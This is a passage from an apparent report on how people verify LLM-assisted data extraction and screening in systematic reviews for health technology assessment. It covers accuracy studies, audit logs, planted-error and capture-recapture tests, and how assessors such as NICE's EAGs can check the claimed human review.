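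**AI drafts and a person verifies.** *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* (Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues) tested Claude on 20 cancer papers. Extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with Claude alone, 64.5 minutes with Claude and human verification, and about 240 minutes without AI. Verification added an hour per article, but the combined process was still almost three hours faster than working without AI. Of the values Claude extracted, 98.2% were correct, and it found 96.6% of the data it should have found.

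The abstract gives no error rate for the verified forms, so it isn't clear what that hour of checking achieved. Claude extracted 117,889 data points, or nearly 5,900 per article if they all came from the 20 test papers. A person checking them in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Even the people who worked without AI would have had only about 2.4 seconds per data point, so many were probably repeats, such as a trial's name on every row. Still, the verifier is very unlikely to have compared every entry separately with the paper.

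The time AI saves varies a good deal. In a comparison within six live reviews, Gartlehner and colleagues found a median saving of 41 minutes per study. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two researchers took 83 seconds per extraction task with AI, at 85% accuracy, and 114 seconds without it, at 80% accuracy.

**Independent work** protects the person from the AI's influence, but it saves less time. If a person still extracts everything, the company saves only the second human extraction and has to pay someone to resolve differences between the person's extraction and the AI's.

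In screening, the result depends heavily on how the team combines the person's answer with the AI's. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes one rule that keeps a record if either the person or the AI would include it, and another that keeps it only if both would. The table applies these rules to an invented review with 5,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant. The accuracy figures come from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025). In that study, the LLM system otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant articles, compared with 81.7% and 98.1%, respectively, for human reviewers.

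| Rule | Relevant studies missed, of 50 | Irrelevant abstracts kept, of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.7 | 104 |
| People alone | 9.2 | 94 |
| Keep if either includes it | 0.3 | 196 |
| Keep only if both include it | 10.5 | 2 |

Adding human reviewers can therefore cut the AI's misses to almost none or increase them sixfold, depending on the rule. The calculation assumes that people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, which overstates the benefit of the "either" rule because both struggle with vague abstracts. The "both" rule is still a poor choice when a missing study could invalidate the submission. Xie and colleagues use a version of it with two LLMs, in which an abstract goes forward only if both models explicitly accept it.

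An **AI second reviewer** checks decisions a person has made. Marwaha, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Adoption in HEOR Through Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Frameworks*, report that in their company's reviews people had to arbitrate about 5% of screening records because the AI disagreed with the reviewer or had low confidence. For 5,000 abstracts, that is about 250. But the 95% agreement they report does not show how many relevant studies the person and the AI both rejected. Agreement was lower for quality appraisal (78%), where the AI tended to be conservative.

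Arbitration can also take longer than expected. *Trust, validation, and accountability* (Fleurence and Chhatwal, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-3.5, as second reviewer, found over 90% of eligible studies but flagged so many irrelevant ones that people had much more to reconcile.

**People see only selected items.** This design works only if the right items are selected. *From API to Action* compared four LLMs on 67 clinical trials and found that disagreement between models was a cautious warning sign. On one difficult field, the models gave the same answer less than half the time, mainly because they worded correct answers differently, and accuracy was still high. The more serious failure was the rare error that all four shared. One such error involved a trial that combined non-invasive and invasive brain stimulation. A team that reviewed only disagreements would have spent its time on differences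 in wording and missed this error.

*Beyond human gold standards* found a similar trade-off with small LLMs. Accuracy rose as the researchers required more models to agree, but the models agreed on fewer abstracts, which left more for people to read. An LLM's own confidence score is a weaker guide than agreement between models. Lin and Yeh warn that their system's scores are uncalibrated, so an entry marked 90% confident may not be right 90% of the time.

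The most extreme version is triage, in which people see only what the AI has accepted. *Compact large language models* notes that this would be fully reliable only if the AI had perfect sensitivity, because nobody checks the studies it rejects. Teams also need the right test before they rely on the AI. In the protocol for *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, the team plans to try its LLM on batches of 300 abstracts and refine it until it agrees with human reviewers on at least 98%. If 6 of the 300 were relevant, a tool that rejected everything would agree with the reviewers on 294, or 98%, and pass.

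### The case for checking everything

Supporters of full checking can argue that nobody knows beforehand where the errors are. In the pancreatic cancer study described earlier, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, no paper's extraction was completely correct, and the share of wrong cost items ranged from 0% to 56% across papers. A team that happened to sample the papers with the fewest errors would have trusted the tool on those where it made the most.

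The most dangerous errors also look right. In *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues (2026) classified failures from studies at their own consultancy. One was a transition probability above 1 in a subgroup, which appeared only when someone recalculated the model. They concluded that reading an output does not catch such errors, but recomputing it, tracing its sources and running pre-specified checks does. This is a good argument for checking every important number, but a company that only reads each item can still miss the errors that matter.

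For screening, *Evidence Informed Validation Framework for Generative AI Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) sets a minimum requirement that two reviewers adjudicate exclusions. The two Llama models tested in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant abstracts, so without human checks the review could have lost between a fifth and a third of them. Other models do much better, but a company can't know whether its tool will do so on a new question until people have checked.

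The drawback is that rereading 4,800 rejected abstracts at 30 seconds each takes 40 hours, which reviewers then can't use to check the assumptions in the economic model.

### The case for matching checks to risk

The HTA bodies and companies that met in January 2025 also debated oversight, at a forum run by HTAi, an international society for HTA. Trowman and colleagues report that the delegates agreed people remain essential throughout, although how much people do may change as the tools improve. They favoured a range of controls: a person might check a sample of the output for low-risk uses, while some uses could be prohibited. They also agreed that AI should not replace a committee's deliberations, and saw a need for a working definition of the levels of human oversight.

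Fleurence and Chhatwal reply that trust has to be earned separately for each task. In their view, LLMs do best on bounded tasks with explicit eligibility criteria or predefined extraction fields, and attempts to automate whole reviews have often disappointed. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a pilot in which AI assistance improved recall in screening by over 70%, but *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that the pilot had only two participants, who had to pick the 10 records most likely to be relevant from sets of 100. That is much easier than screening thousands.

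The economic reasoning is stronger. Checking an item is worthwhile if

error rate × detection rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check.

If a check takes 5 minutes, the LLM is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer finds 80% of its errors, the check is worth doing only if catching an error is worth more than 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) minutes of the reviewer's time, or just over five hours. Catching an error in the tablet's yearly risk would easily be worth that, but catching a misspelt author's name would not.

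Published schemes classify the risk differently, however. *Beyond efficiency* (Cossio and Gilardino, 2026) classifies uses of AI by task, with formatting and search strings at the lowest level, screening and extraction in the middle, and decision support at the top. *Operationalizing Responsible AI Use in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Eichinger, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) classifies the review by its purpose, and its highest category includes any review that informs decision making. Screening studies of the heart-failure tablet is therefore medium risk in the first scheme and high risk in the second. An error in a search string can change which trials reach the committee, which is a reason to classify by purpose.

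Patients may also judge the risks differently from analysts. In *Generative artificial intelligence in health technology assessment*, written for HTAi's interest group on patient and citizen involvement, Pearce and Silva (2026) ask which people are in the loop, since most frameworks are written with experts in mind. Using an LLM to summarise patients' submissions, which an HTA body might consider low-risk, could give the committee the wrong impression of what matters to patients even if an analyst found every sentence accurate. For example, patients taking the tablet might write mostly about exhaustion, while the summary emphasises hospital visits. Pearce and Silva want patients to help set the risk categories before the tools are in routine use.

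Trowman and colleagues mention a survey in which European patient groups strongly supported AI's potential to improve healthcare but raised concerns about privacy, bias and transparency.

### The case for letting AI finish some steps alone

If an LLM screens better than people, requiring people to approve its decisions could make the review worse. Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Their otto-SR system outperformed people at screening 32,357 citations, and it extracted 4,495 data points with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people.

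They then used it to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may have been more recent. For a review of nutrition before surgery, Fleurence and Chhatwal report that the system found five more eligible studies. With these included, the updated analysis found that immune-enhancing nutrition shortened hospital stays by about a day, whereas the original review had found no clear effect. Requiring a human check does not protect patients when people miss relevant studies.

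But two people reviewed every discrepancy and also verified the screening and extraction behind the new meta-analyses. The project shows that AI can find what people overlook, though its final results came from AI and people together.

The evidence also varies by step. *Validation of an AI-Assisted Evidence Synthesis in HEOR* (2026) reports 95.5% accuracy for AI extraction and 92.1% for people, but most of the AI's errors were in calculating effect sizes, which feed directly into an economic model. AI has done worse at searching. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* cites an earlier review in which AI searches missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies. Those tools are now old, but a company would need new results specifically for searching before letting AI do that step alone.

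### Do people and AI do better together?

Most studies of human checking compare people who have AI with people who don't. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that people with AI can do better in this comparison just by following an AI that is more accurate than they are. In that case, it is unclear why a person should be involved, except for legal or ethical reasons. A better test is whether the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

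On average, a person working with AI does not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

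The studies varied so much that the average does not predict how well someone will check a hazard ratio against a trial paper. AI agents also did almost all the work for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong statistics.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a company might gain more by having AI extract the numbers and experts choose the analysis than by having both do the same work.

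Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average understates how well people and AI can work together. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 had given participants feedback on the correct answers. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12 standard deviations), and without it slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. Still, a company could tell its reviewers which errors a later check had found with little effort.

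### What divides the three positions

Part of the disagreement is about how often people make mistakes. Human extraction accuracy was 80% in Cao and colleagues' test and 92% in *Validation of an AI-Assisted Evidence Synthesis*, so an LLM that gets 93% right is far better than the first group and about as good as the second. A company that wants to remove a human check should therefore measure its own reviewers on the same material as the tool, using the arrangement it plans to replace. If that arrangement is two people working independently, outperforming one screener does not show that the tool can match it.

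A missed error that makes the tablet look better is expensive for the health system but may cost the company nothing. If the company alone decides which items are low-risk, it may check the wrong items, even with honest intentions. An HTA body could reduce this problem by naming the items that people must always check.

Better data would not settle the disagreement about accountability. The EU principles rule out fully automating a step unless a person is ultimately responsible for it, but someone can be responsible for a result they have never seen. Fleurence and Chhatwal want people to answer for the choice of methods, the validation of outputs and the final decision. *Augmenting the Analyst or Assisting the Assistant* (2026) similarly argues that experts should help design the workflow, not only validate its outputs. On this view, a statistician who designed and tested the extraction process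 could answer for its results without rereading each one, much as statisticians use standard software without repeating its arithmetic. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM may behave differently after an update.

Pearce and Silva argue that patients need to know who is accountable for an AI-supported decision and how they can challenge it. If a patient asks why the committee used a hazard ratio of 0.72, "the tool was 98% accurate in testing" is a poor answer. Someone should have checked that number, which takes only a few minutes. For the 4,800 rejected abstracts, good evidence that few relevant studies were among them would be more useful than a statement that someone looked at them all.

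## How can others verify that a review took place and worked?

Suppose the company behind the heart-failure tablet tells NICE that an experienced analyst reviewed all the data its LLM extracted. NICE could take this to mean that a review took place, that the analyst did it properly, and that the analyst found the errors. Each of these three claims needs different evidence, because an analyst can sign a form without opening it, or work carefully for a week and still miss the interim hazard ratio of 0.72.

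A signature supports only the claim that a review took place. To show that the analyst did the review properly, the company needs records made at the time, such as which passage of the trial paper the analyst compared with each value. Showing that the analyst found the errors requires a test that reveals or estimates how many there were.

### What should the record contain?

The table shows a useful record for one value, the tablet's hazard ratio.

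| Record | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's draft | 0.72 | Whether the draft was wrong |
| Value after review | 0.83 | Whether the change was right |
| Reviewer | A named statistician outside the product team | Competence and conflicts of interest |
| Time | Opened at 10:04, saved at 10:11 | Whether there was time to read the paper |
| Source passage | Final analysis, results table, page 9 | Whether the number is there, and what it measures |
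| Reason for the change | The protocol requires the final analysis | Whether the reviewer used the right target |
| Model version and prompt | Name, version and date; "Extract the hazard ratio for worsening" | What may have caused the error, and where else it may occur |

In this example, the prompt did not specify which analysis to use. An outsider who sees that will also want to look at the hazard ratios from the other trials. Most of the items the EU principles require belong in the last row, which describes the software.

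The company also has to keep records for the values the reviewer accepted. If the log covers only changes, and the reviewer changed 20 of 2,000 values, it contains no evidence that anyone looked at the other 1,980. A source passage that the reviewer picked out is fairly good evidence that they checked a value. If the LLM supplied the passage and the reviewer only clicked to accept it, the log should record that, because otherwise the LLM's output could be mistaken for evidence of human review.

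It is easier to show from records that a review was inadequate than that it was careful. If one analyst approved 2,000 values in two hours, or 3.6 seconds each, an EAG can safely conclude that the analyst did not check every value against the trial papers. If the log shows seven minutes for a value, the analyst may have read the paper closely or may have been away from the desk.

### Why a low correction rate proves little

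An analyst who corrects 20 of 2,000 values has a correction rate of 1% whether the LLM made 22 errors and the analyst missed two, or it made 100 and the analyst missed 80.

A falling edit rate is just as hard to interpret. It should fall when a company upgrades to a better tool, but it will also fall if reviewers get bored. A high rate doesn't prove that the review worked either, since reviewers may be rewording correct entries or replacing correct values with wrong ones.

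An outsider who has both the LLM's draft and the finished form can separate these explanations. Suppose an EAG extracts 200 randomly chosen values itself and resolves any differences by checking the papers. It finds that 12 of the LLM's values were wrong, that the company's reviewer corrected nine of them, and that the reviewer also changed one correct value to a wrong one. The finished form then has four errors in the sample, and the reviewer's detection rate was 75%. With only 12 LLM errors in the sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

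### What do reporting guidelines ask for?

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, propose a checklist for systematic reviews that use LLMs, to supplement PRISMA 2020, the standard reporting checklist. Under their proposal, authors should state who reviewed the AI's output, what proportion was checked, whether the reviewers worked independently, how they made corrections and resolved disagreements, and who had final responsibility. Authors should also report how many records were processed by people, by AI or by both, what errors and corrections occurred, and how they looked for wrongly excluded studies. Where law and ethics allow, they should share audit logs and raw outputs.

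This covers most of the record in the table. The main gap is the hours people spent, which the checklist mentions only as evidence for a claim that AI saved effort. Authors who make no such claim can leave the hours out, even though they are one of the easiest ways to spot a nominal review.

The checklist has five levels of technical detail, from off-the-shelf software to systems of several AI agents. Zabaleta and Lin stress that these levels do not measure risk. They expect stronger validation for a simple product that excludes records on its own than for an elaborate system whose text people check in full. Their proposal, a preprint from September 2026, is not an official PRISMA extension and has not gone through a formal consensus process or user testing.

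A working group of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, developed ELEVATE-GenAI, a guideline to which NICE already refers companies. Its ten domains include accuracy, factual verification and data privacy. According to Fleurence, the guideline's first author, and Chhatwal, it requires authors to document where and how people oversee the AI, how they verify its output, and how they resolve disagreements with it. This is a strong reading of the guideline, because much of the checklist concerns the LLM's performance, and authors could probably describe their fact-checking in general terms without saying how many values anyone checked.

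Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, proposes a third list, TRACE-HEOR, which is more specific about human review. Companies would have to report what fraction of the AI's output people reviewed, who the reviewers were, what qualifications they had and how often they disagreed with the AI. Companies would also have to archive their prompts, code, model versions and intermediate outputs when they submit. Baser, who also works for a health economics consultancy, presents the list as a starting draft.

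He writes that an assessor with access only to the submission can verify every item. This seems too optimistic for human oversight. An assessor can see that the company reported reviewing 100% of the output, but needs the logs to check whether it did. The disagreement rate has the same weakness as the correction rate, because careful reviewers of a good tool and careless reviewers of a bad one can report the same figure.

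### How often do authors comply?

In *Are AI-Assisted Evidence Reviews HTA-Ready?*, Singh, Tang and colleagues scored 17 studies of LLMs in cancer reviews against the ELEVATE-GenAI reporting guidelines. The median score was 75% (range 50% to 83%). Accuracy was clearly reported in 88% of the studies and factual verification in 76%, but 94% did not report on security or data privacy. The abstract has no separate figure for human review.

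The scores are inflated because a domain that a study did not report still earned one point out of three. A study that reported nothing would have scored 33%.

Evidence on commercial software is less encouraging. Zabaleta and Lin analysed 888 papers on automating reviews. Among papers on screening published since 2023, 39.3% of those about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 3.8% of those about LLMs. These figures measure whether authors evaluated the tool, not whether people checked its output. The gap may arise because many LLM papers set out to test a method, while authors who use a commercial product often just want to finish a review. But a company preparing a submission is more like the second group, so an EAG shouldn't expect the level of detail found in research papers.

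Reports of medical trials have a similar problem. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* examined 74 trial reports and found that many described the interaction between people and AI poorly and gave incomplete information about the software version. Only 12.2% cited CONSORT-AI, the guideline written for such trials. The review points out that some authors may not know about a reporting item, but that other items may not suit generative AI, in which case more publicity would not help.

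HTA assessors rarely have any disclosed AI use to audit. Baser cites a poster that found AI use disclosed in 3 of 1,391 documents from NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and Germany's IQWiG. All three were NICE appraisals. One used AI to screen studies, one to search for factors that might alter a treatment's effect, and one to process text. *Where Is AI in Evidence Synthesis for NICE HTA Submissions?* looked at 288 NICE appraisals and found only the last two of these. *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews* looked at 191 cancer submissions to NICE and found that AI was used infrequently and only for literature reviews.

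These studies count only disclosed use of AI, and surveys suggest that actual use is much more common. Baser thinks the most likely explanation is that companies believe they need to declare AI only when it wrote the text, not when it selected the studies. That may be true in general, but it is a weak excuse at NICE, which has asked companies since August 2024 to declare AI used in any part of the evidence. Some of the documents are older than that request, though; the cancer study, for example, goes back to January 2022.

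*Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines*, which covers documents up to May 2026, found inconsistent reporting that often left out validation, performance and limitations. Appraisals still in progress gave more detail but were too few to show a trend.

### Planting known errors

A company can measure its reviewer's detection rate by planting errors. After the LLM has filled in the form, a colleague who will not take part in the review chooses 40 values, confirms that they are correct, changes them and keeps a list of the changes. The reviewer then checks the form as usual. Finally, the colleague counts how many planted errors the reviewer found and restores the correct values so that no planted errors remain in the form.

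If the reviewer finds 30 of the 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. Suppose the reviewer also found 60 real errors. If these were 75% of the total, there were 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 real errors, and about 20 remain. Across the confidence interval, the number remaining ranges from about 10 to 40. Planting 160 errors would narrow the interval to about 68% to 81% but take four times as much work.

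The estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer finds 75% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, 60 real errors remain instead of 20. The company can make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes its LLM made in earlier reviews. It should also delete some correct entries, because omissions are common in AI extraction.

The colleague should count each type of error separately, because an average detection rate can hide which type remains. Suppose the 40 planted errors are 20 obvious slips and 20 numbers from the wrong analysis, and the reviewer finds 19 of the slips and 11 of the wrong numbers. The real errors the reviewer finds include 38 slips and 22 numbers from the wrong analysis.

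| Type of error | Detection rate in the test | Real errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious slip | 95% | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong analysis | 55% | 22 | 40 | 18 |

The total is still 20, but the company now knows what a second check should look for.

Planting errors can also change how reviewers behave. If an LLM makes only 10 errors in 2,000 values, adding 40 raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than in an ordinary review, so the test will tend to overstate how well they normally catch errors, especially when the LLM makes few of its own. Spreading a few planted errors over many reviews would reduce this effect.

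### Comparing what two reviewers found

If two people review the same form independently, the company can estimate how many errors they missed without planting any. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total:

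30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about 4 remain. A standard approximation puts the upper limit on remaining errors at about 9.

The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. Suppose the form contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer notices, because both read the LLM's draft first and its choice of analysis looked reasonable to them. The true total is 60 and 24 errors remain, but the formula still estimates that 4 remain. The estimate will therefore tend to be too low when both reviewers have seen the same AI draft. It can be too high if they divide the work informally, for example with one concentrating on tables and the other on text, because they will then find few errors in common.

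A company can reduce the first problem by having one of the two reviewers extract the data without seeing the draft. It must also save each reviewer's list before they confer, and remove any flagged "errors" that turn out to be correct values. Teams that already use double review could do this with almost no extra work, but they lose the information if they keep only the agreed list.

### Sampling the studies that AI excluded

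Neither method helps much with 10,000 abstracts that a screening tool has rejected. The company can instead have people read a random sample of them.

A review can miss many relevant studies even if a check of 300 rejected abstracts finds none. If 1% of all the rejected abstracts were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, which means 100 missed studies among 10,000 rejected abstracts. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this rate.) If the review had included 50 relevant studies and missed 100, it would have found only a third of the relevant studies.

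To rule out more than 10 missed studies with the same confidence, people would have to read about 2,600 of the 10,000 abstracts. At 30 seconds each, that takes almost 22 hours, compared with two and a half hours for the sample of 300.

These figures also hold only if the readers recognise every relevant study they see. If they recognise 80%, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with about 125 missed studies. The readers should not see the tool's reason for rejecting an abstract, since it could persuade them to agree.

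If the readers find one relevant study in the sample, the best estimate is that there are about 33 among the 10,000. The team then has to work out why the tool rejected that study and screen similar records again, because adding only the one study to the review would probably leave others missing.

The company can find more mistakes by reading the rejected records that the tool scored closest to its cut-off. This is a good way to recover studies, but the result can't be extrapolated to all 10,000 records because the team chose doubtful ones. A sound plan would use both kinds of sample and report them separately.

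### What can an EAG do with a submission?

The most direct check is for the EAG to re-extract every input that strongly affects the ICER, plus a random sample of the others. If it finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen values, up to about 5% of the rest could still be wrong, so the random sample is useful mainly for detecting a very poor review. When the EAG's value differs from the company's, someone has to check the original paper, because EAG staff make mistakes too.

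The EAG can rerun the economic model with different values to find out which inputs matter. The tablet's yearly risk deserves a full check, because a small error in it nearly doubles the ICER. If an AI-extracted cost changes the ICER by only £200, the EAG doesn't need to check it. Baser wants companies to do this testing themselves, in what he calls a decision reversal analysis. They would replace the AI's contribution with the result of the older method, or with a plausible worst case, and report whether the ICER crosses the threshold. Baser considers this the most useful of his ten items for a committee. However, the result depends on who chooses the worst case, and a company could choose a mild one.

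Rerunning the company's file only confirms that the model produces the reported ICER. An independent rebuild tests more, but a mismatch does not necessarily mean the AI made an error, because models built by people are often hard to reproduce too. Baser cites an attempt to rebuild five published economic analyses, in which two matched fully and two could not be replicated at all. In another project, the cost-effectiveness ratios of four rebuilt obesity models ranged from 3.0% below to 17.9% above the originals.

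The EAG can also request logs. The full record of the 15 most important inputs would probably be more useful than a log of everything, since nobody will read a log of 2,000 values. The EAG could choose the inputs after the company submits, so that the company cannot prepare a few good records in advance.

Finally, the EAG can ask the person who did the review which mistakes the LLM kept making, which entries were hard to settle, and why the hazard ratio is 0.83 and not 0.72. Someone who did the work should have specific answers. But the company has 14 days to reply, long enough for colleagues to construct a good reason that nobody had at the time. The answers are more convincing if they match a log from the original review.

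*Use of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a survey of guidance from nine HTA bodies, confirms that they share no standard acceptance criteria. An EAG that estimates 20 errors remain therefore has to decide for itself whether that is too many.

### What gets in the way?

A full log may contain unpublished trial results, confidential prices and passages from copyrighted articles. The company can share it with the EAG in confidence, but then patients and other researchers have to rely on the EAG's account of it. Fleurence and Chhatwal note that in many countries it is unclear whether uploading such material to an outside AI service counts as disclosing it. Until that is settled, an EAG may have to check a confidential model by hand or with software that runs on its own computers.

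An EAG might want to rerun the company's prompt to see whether it gets the same values. Zabaleta and Lin warn that vendor-hosted LLMs can change while the published review stays the same, so a different answer several months later does not show that the company misreported anything. The archive therefore has to include the original output.

Reviewers' skills can change too. At the workshops for its report on AI in economic modelling, NICE heard concerns that junior economists could lose skills if AI takes over basic modelling tasks. Baser cites an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study does not prove that AI caused the decline, and reading trial papers is a different skill, but the result is a reason to repeat the tests even if the software stays the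 same.

**Time.** Suppose an EAG spends 10 minutes on each of 15 important inputs, 5 minutes on each of 60 randomly chosen values and 30 seconds on each of 300 rejected abstracts. These checks would take 10 hours, plus any time needed to resolve differences. According to Baser, the EU expected about 50 joint assessments of medicines in 2026. At 10 hours each, the checks would take about 500 hours. He argues that AI will let companies produce more dossiers, while the work of checking them falls to assessors.

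It would be fairer for companies to run the larger tests and for assessors to check a sample of the results. But a company that tests its own reviewer has an interest in a good score, so someone outside the product team should plant the errors or draw the random sample. NICE wants projects to record their hours to find out how much time AI saves. Those records would also help an EAG judge whether a claimed review was possible.

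### Which of these methods do HTA bodies use?

Most tests that measure detection come from other fields. Software testers plant faults in programs, accountants examine random samples of transactions, and lawyers check a sample of the documents a search has discarded for anything relevant.

| Method | Standing in HTA | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions and a critique | Standard practice for EAGs | HTA |
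| Rerunning and changing the company's model | Possible because NICE requires a working model; EAGs often make their own changes | Economic modelling |
| Black-box tests | NICE uses a checklist for its guideline models | Software testing |
| Requests for prompts | Allowed for in the EU principles | Auditing |
| Planted errors | Researchers have used them to test AI model checkers | Software testing |
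| Capture-recapture | Not in NICE's list of principles for economic models | Ecology, later software inspection |
| Random samples of AI output | Delegates at the HTAi forum favoured them for low-risk uses | Auditing and legal document review |

In October 2025, NICE's HTA Innovation Laboratory suggested trying out AI in a full assessment through a "mock" appraisal run alongside a standard one. The company could use AI to prepare the submission and people at the EAG could write the critique, or people could prepare the submission and the EAG could use AI for its critique. In a third version, NICE would use generative AI to help develop one of its own models. The laboratory calls this a logical next step but sets no start date, and it says that its reports do not indicate NICE's future position.

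The version with an AI-assisted submission would be the most informative about human review, provided that NICE also measured how many errors people found. NICE could plant errors throughout the mock submission, then count how many the company's reviewer caught, how many of the rest the EAG caught, and how many reached the committee. Planting errors would be hard to justify in a live appraisal, where a forgotten one might affect patients. Comparing the mock appraisal's ICER with the standard one would not be enough, since the two could agree by chance or differ because of reasonable choices.
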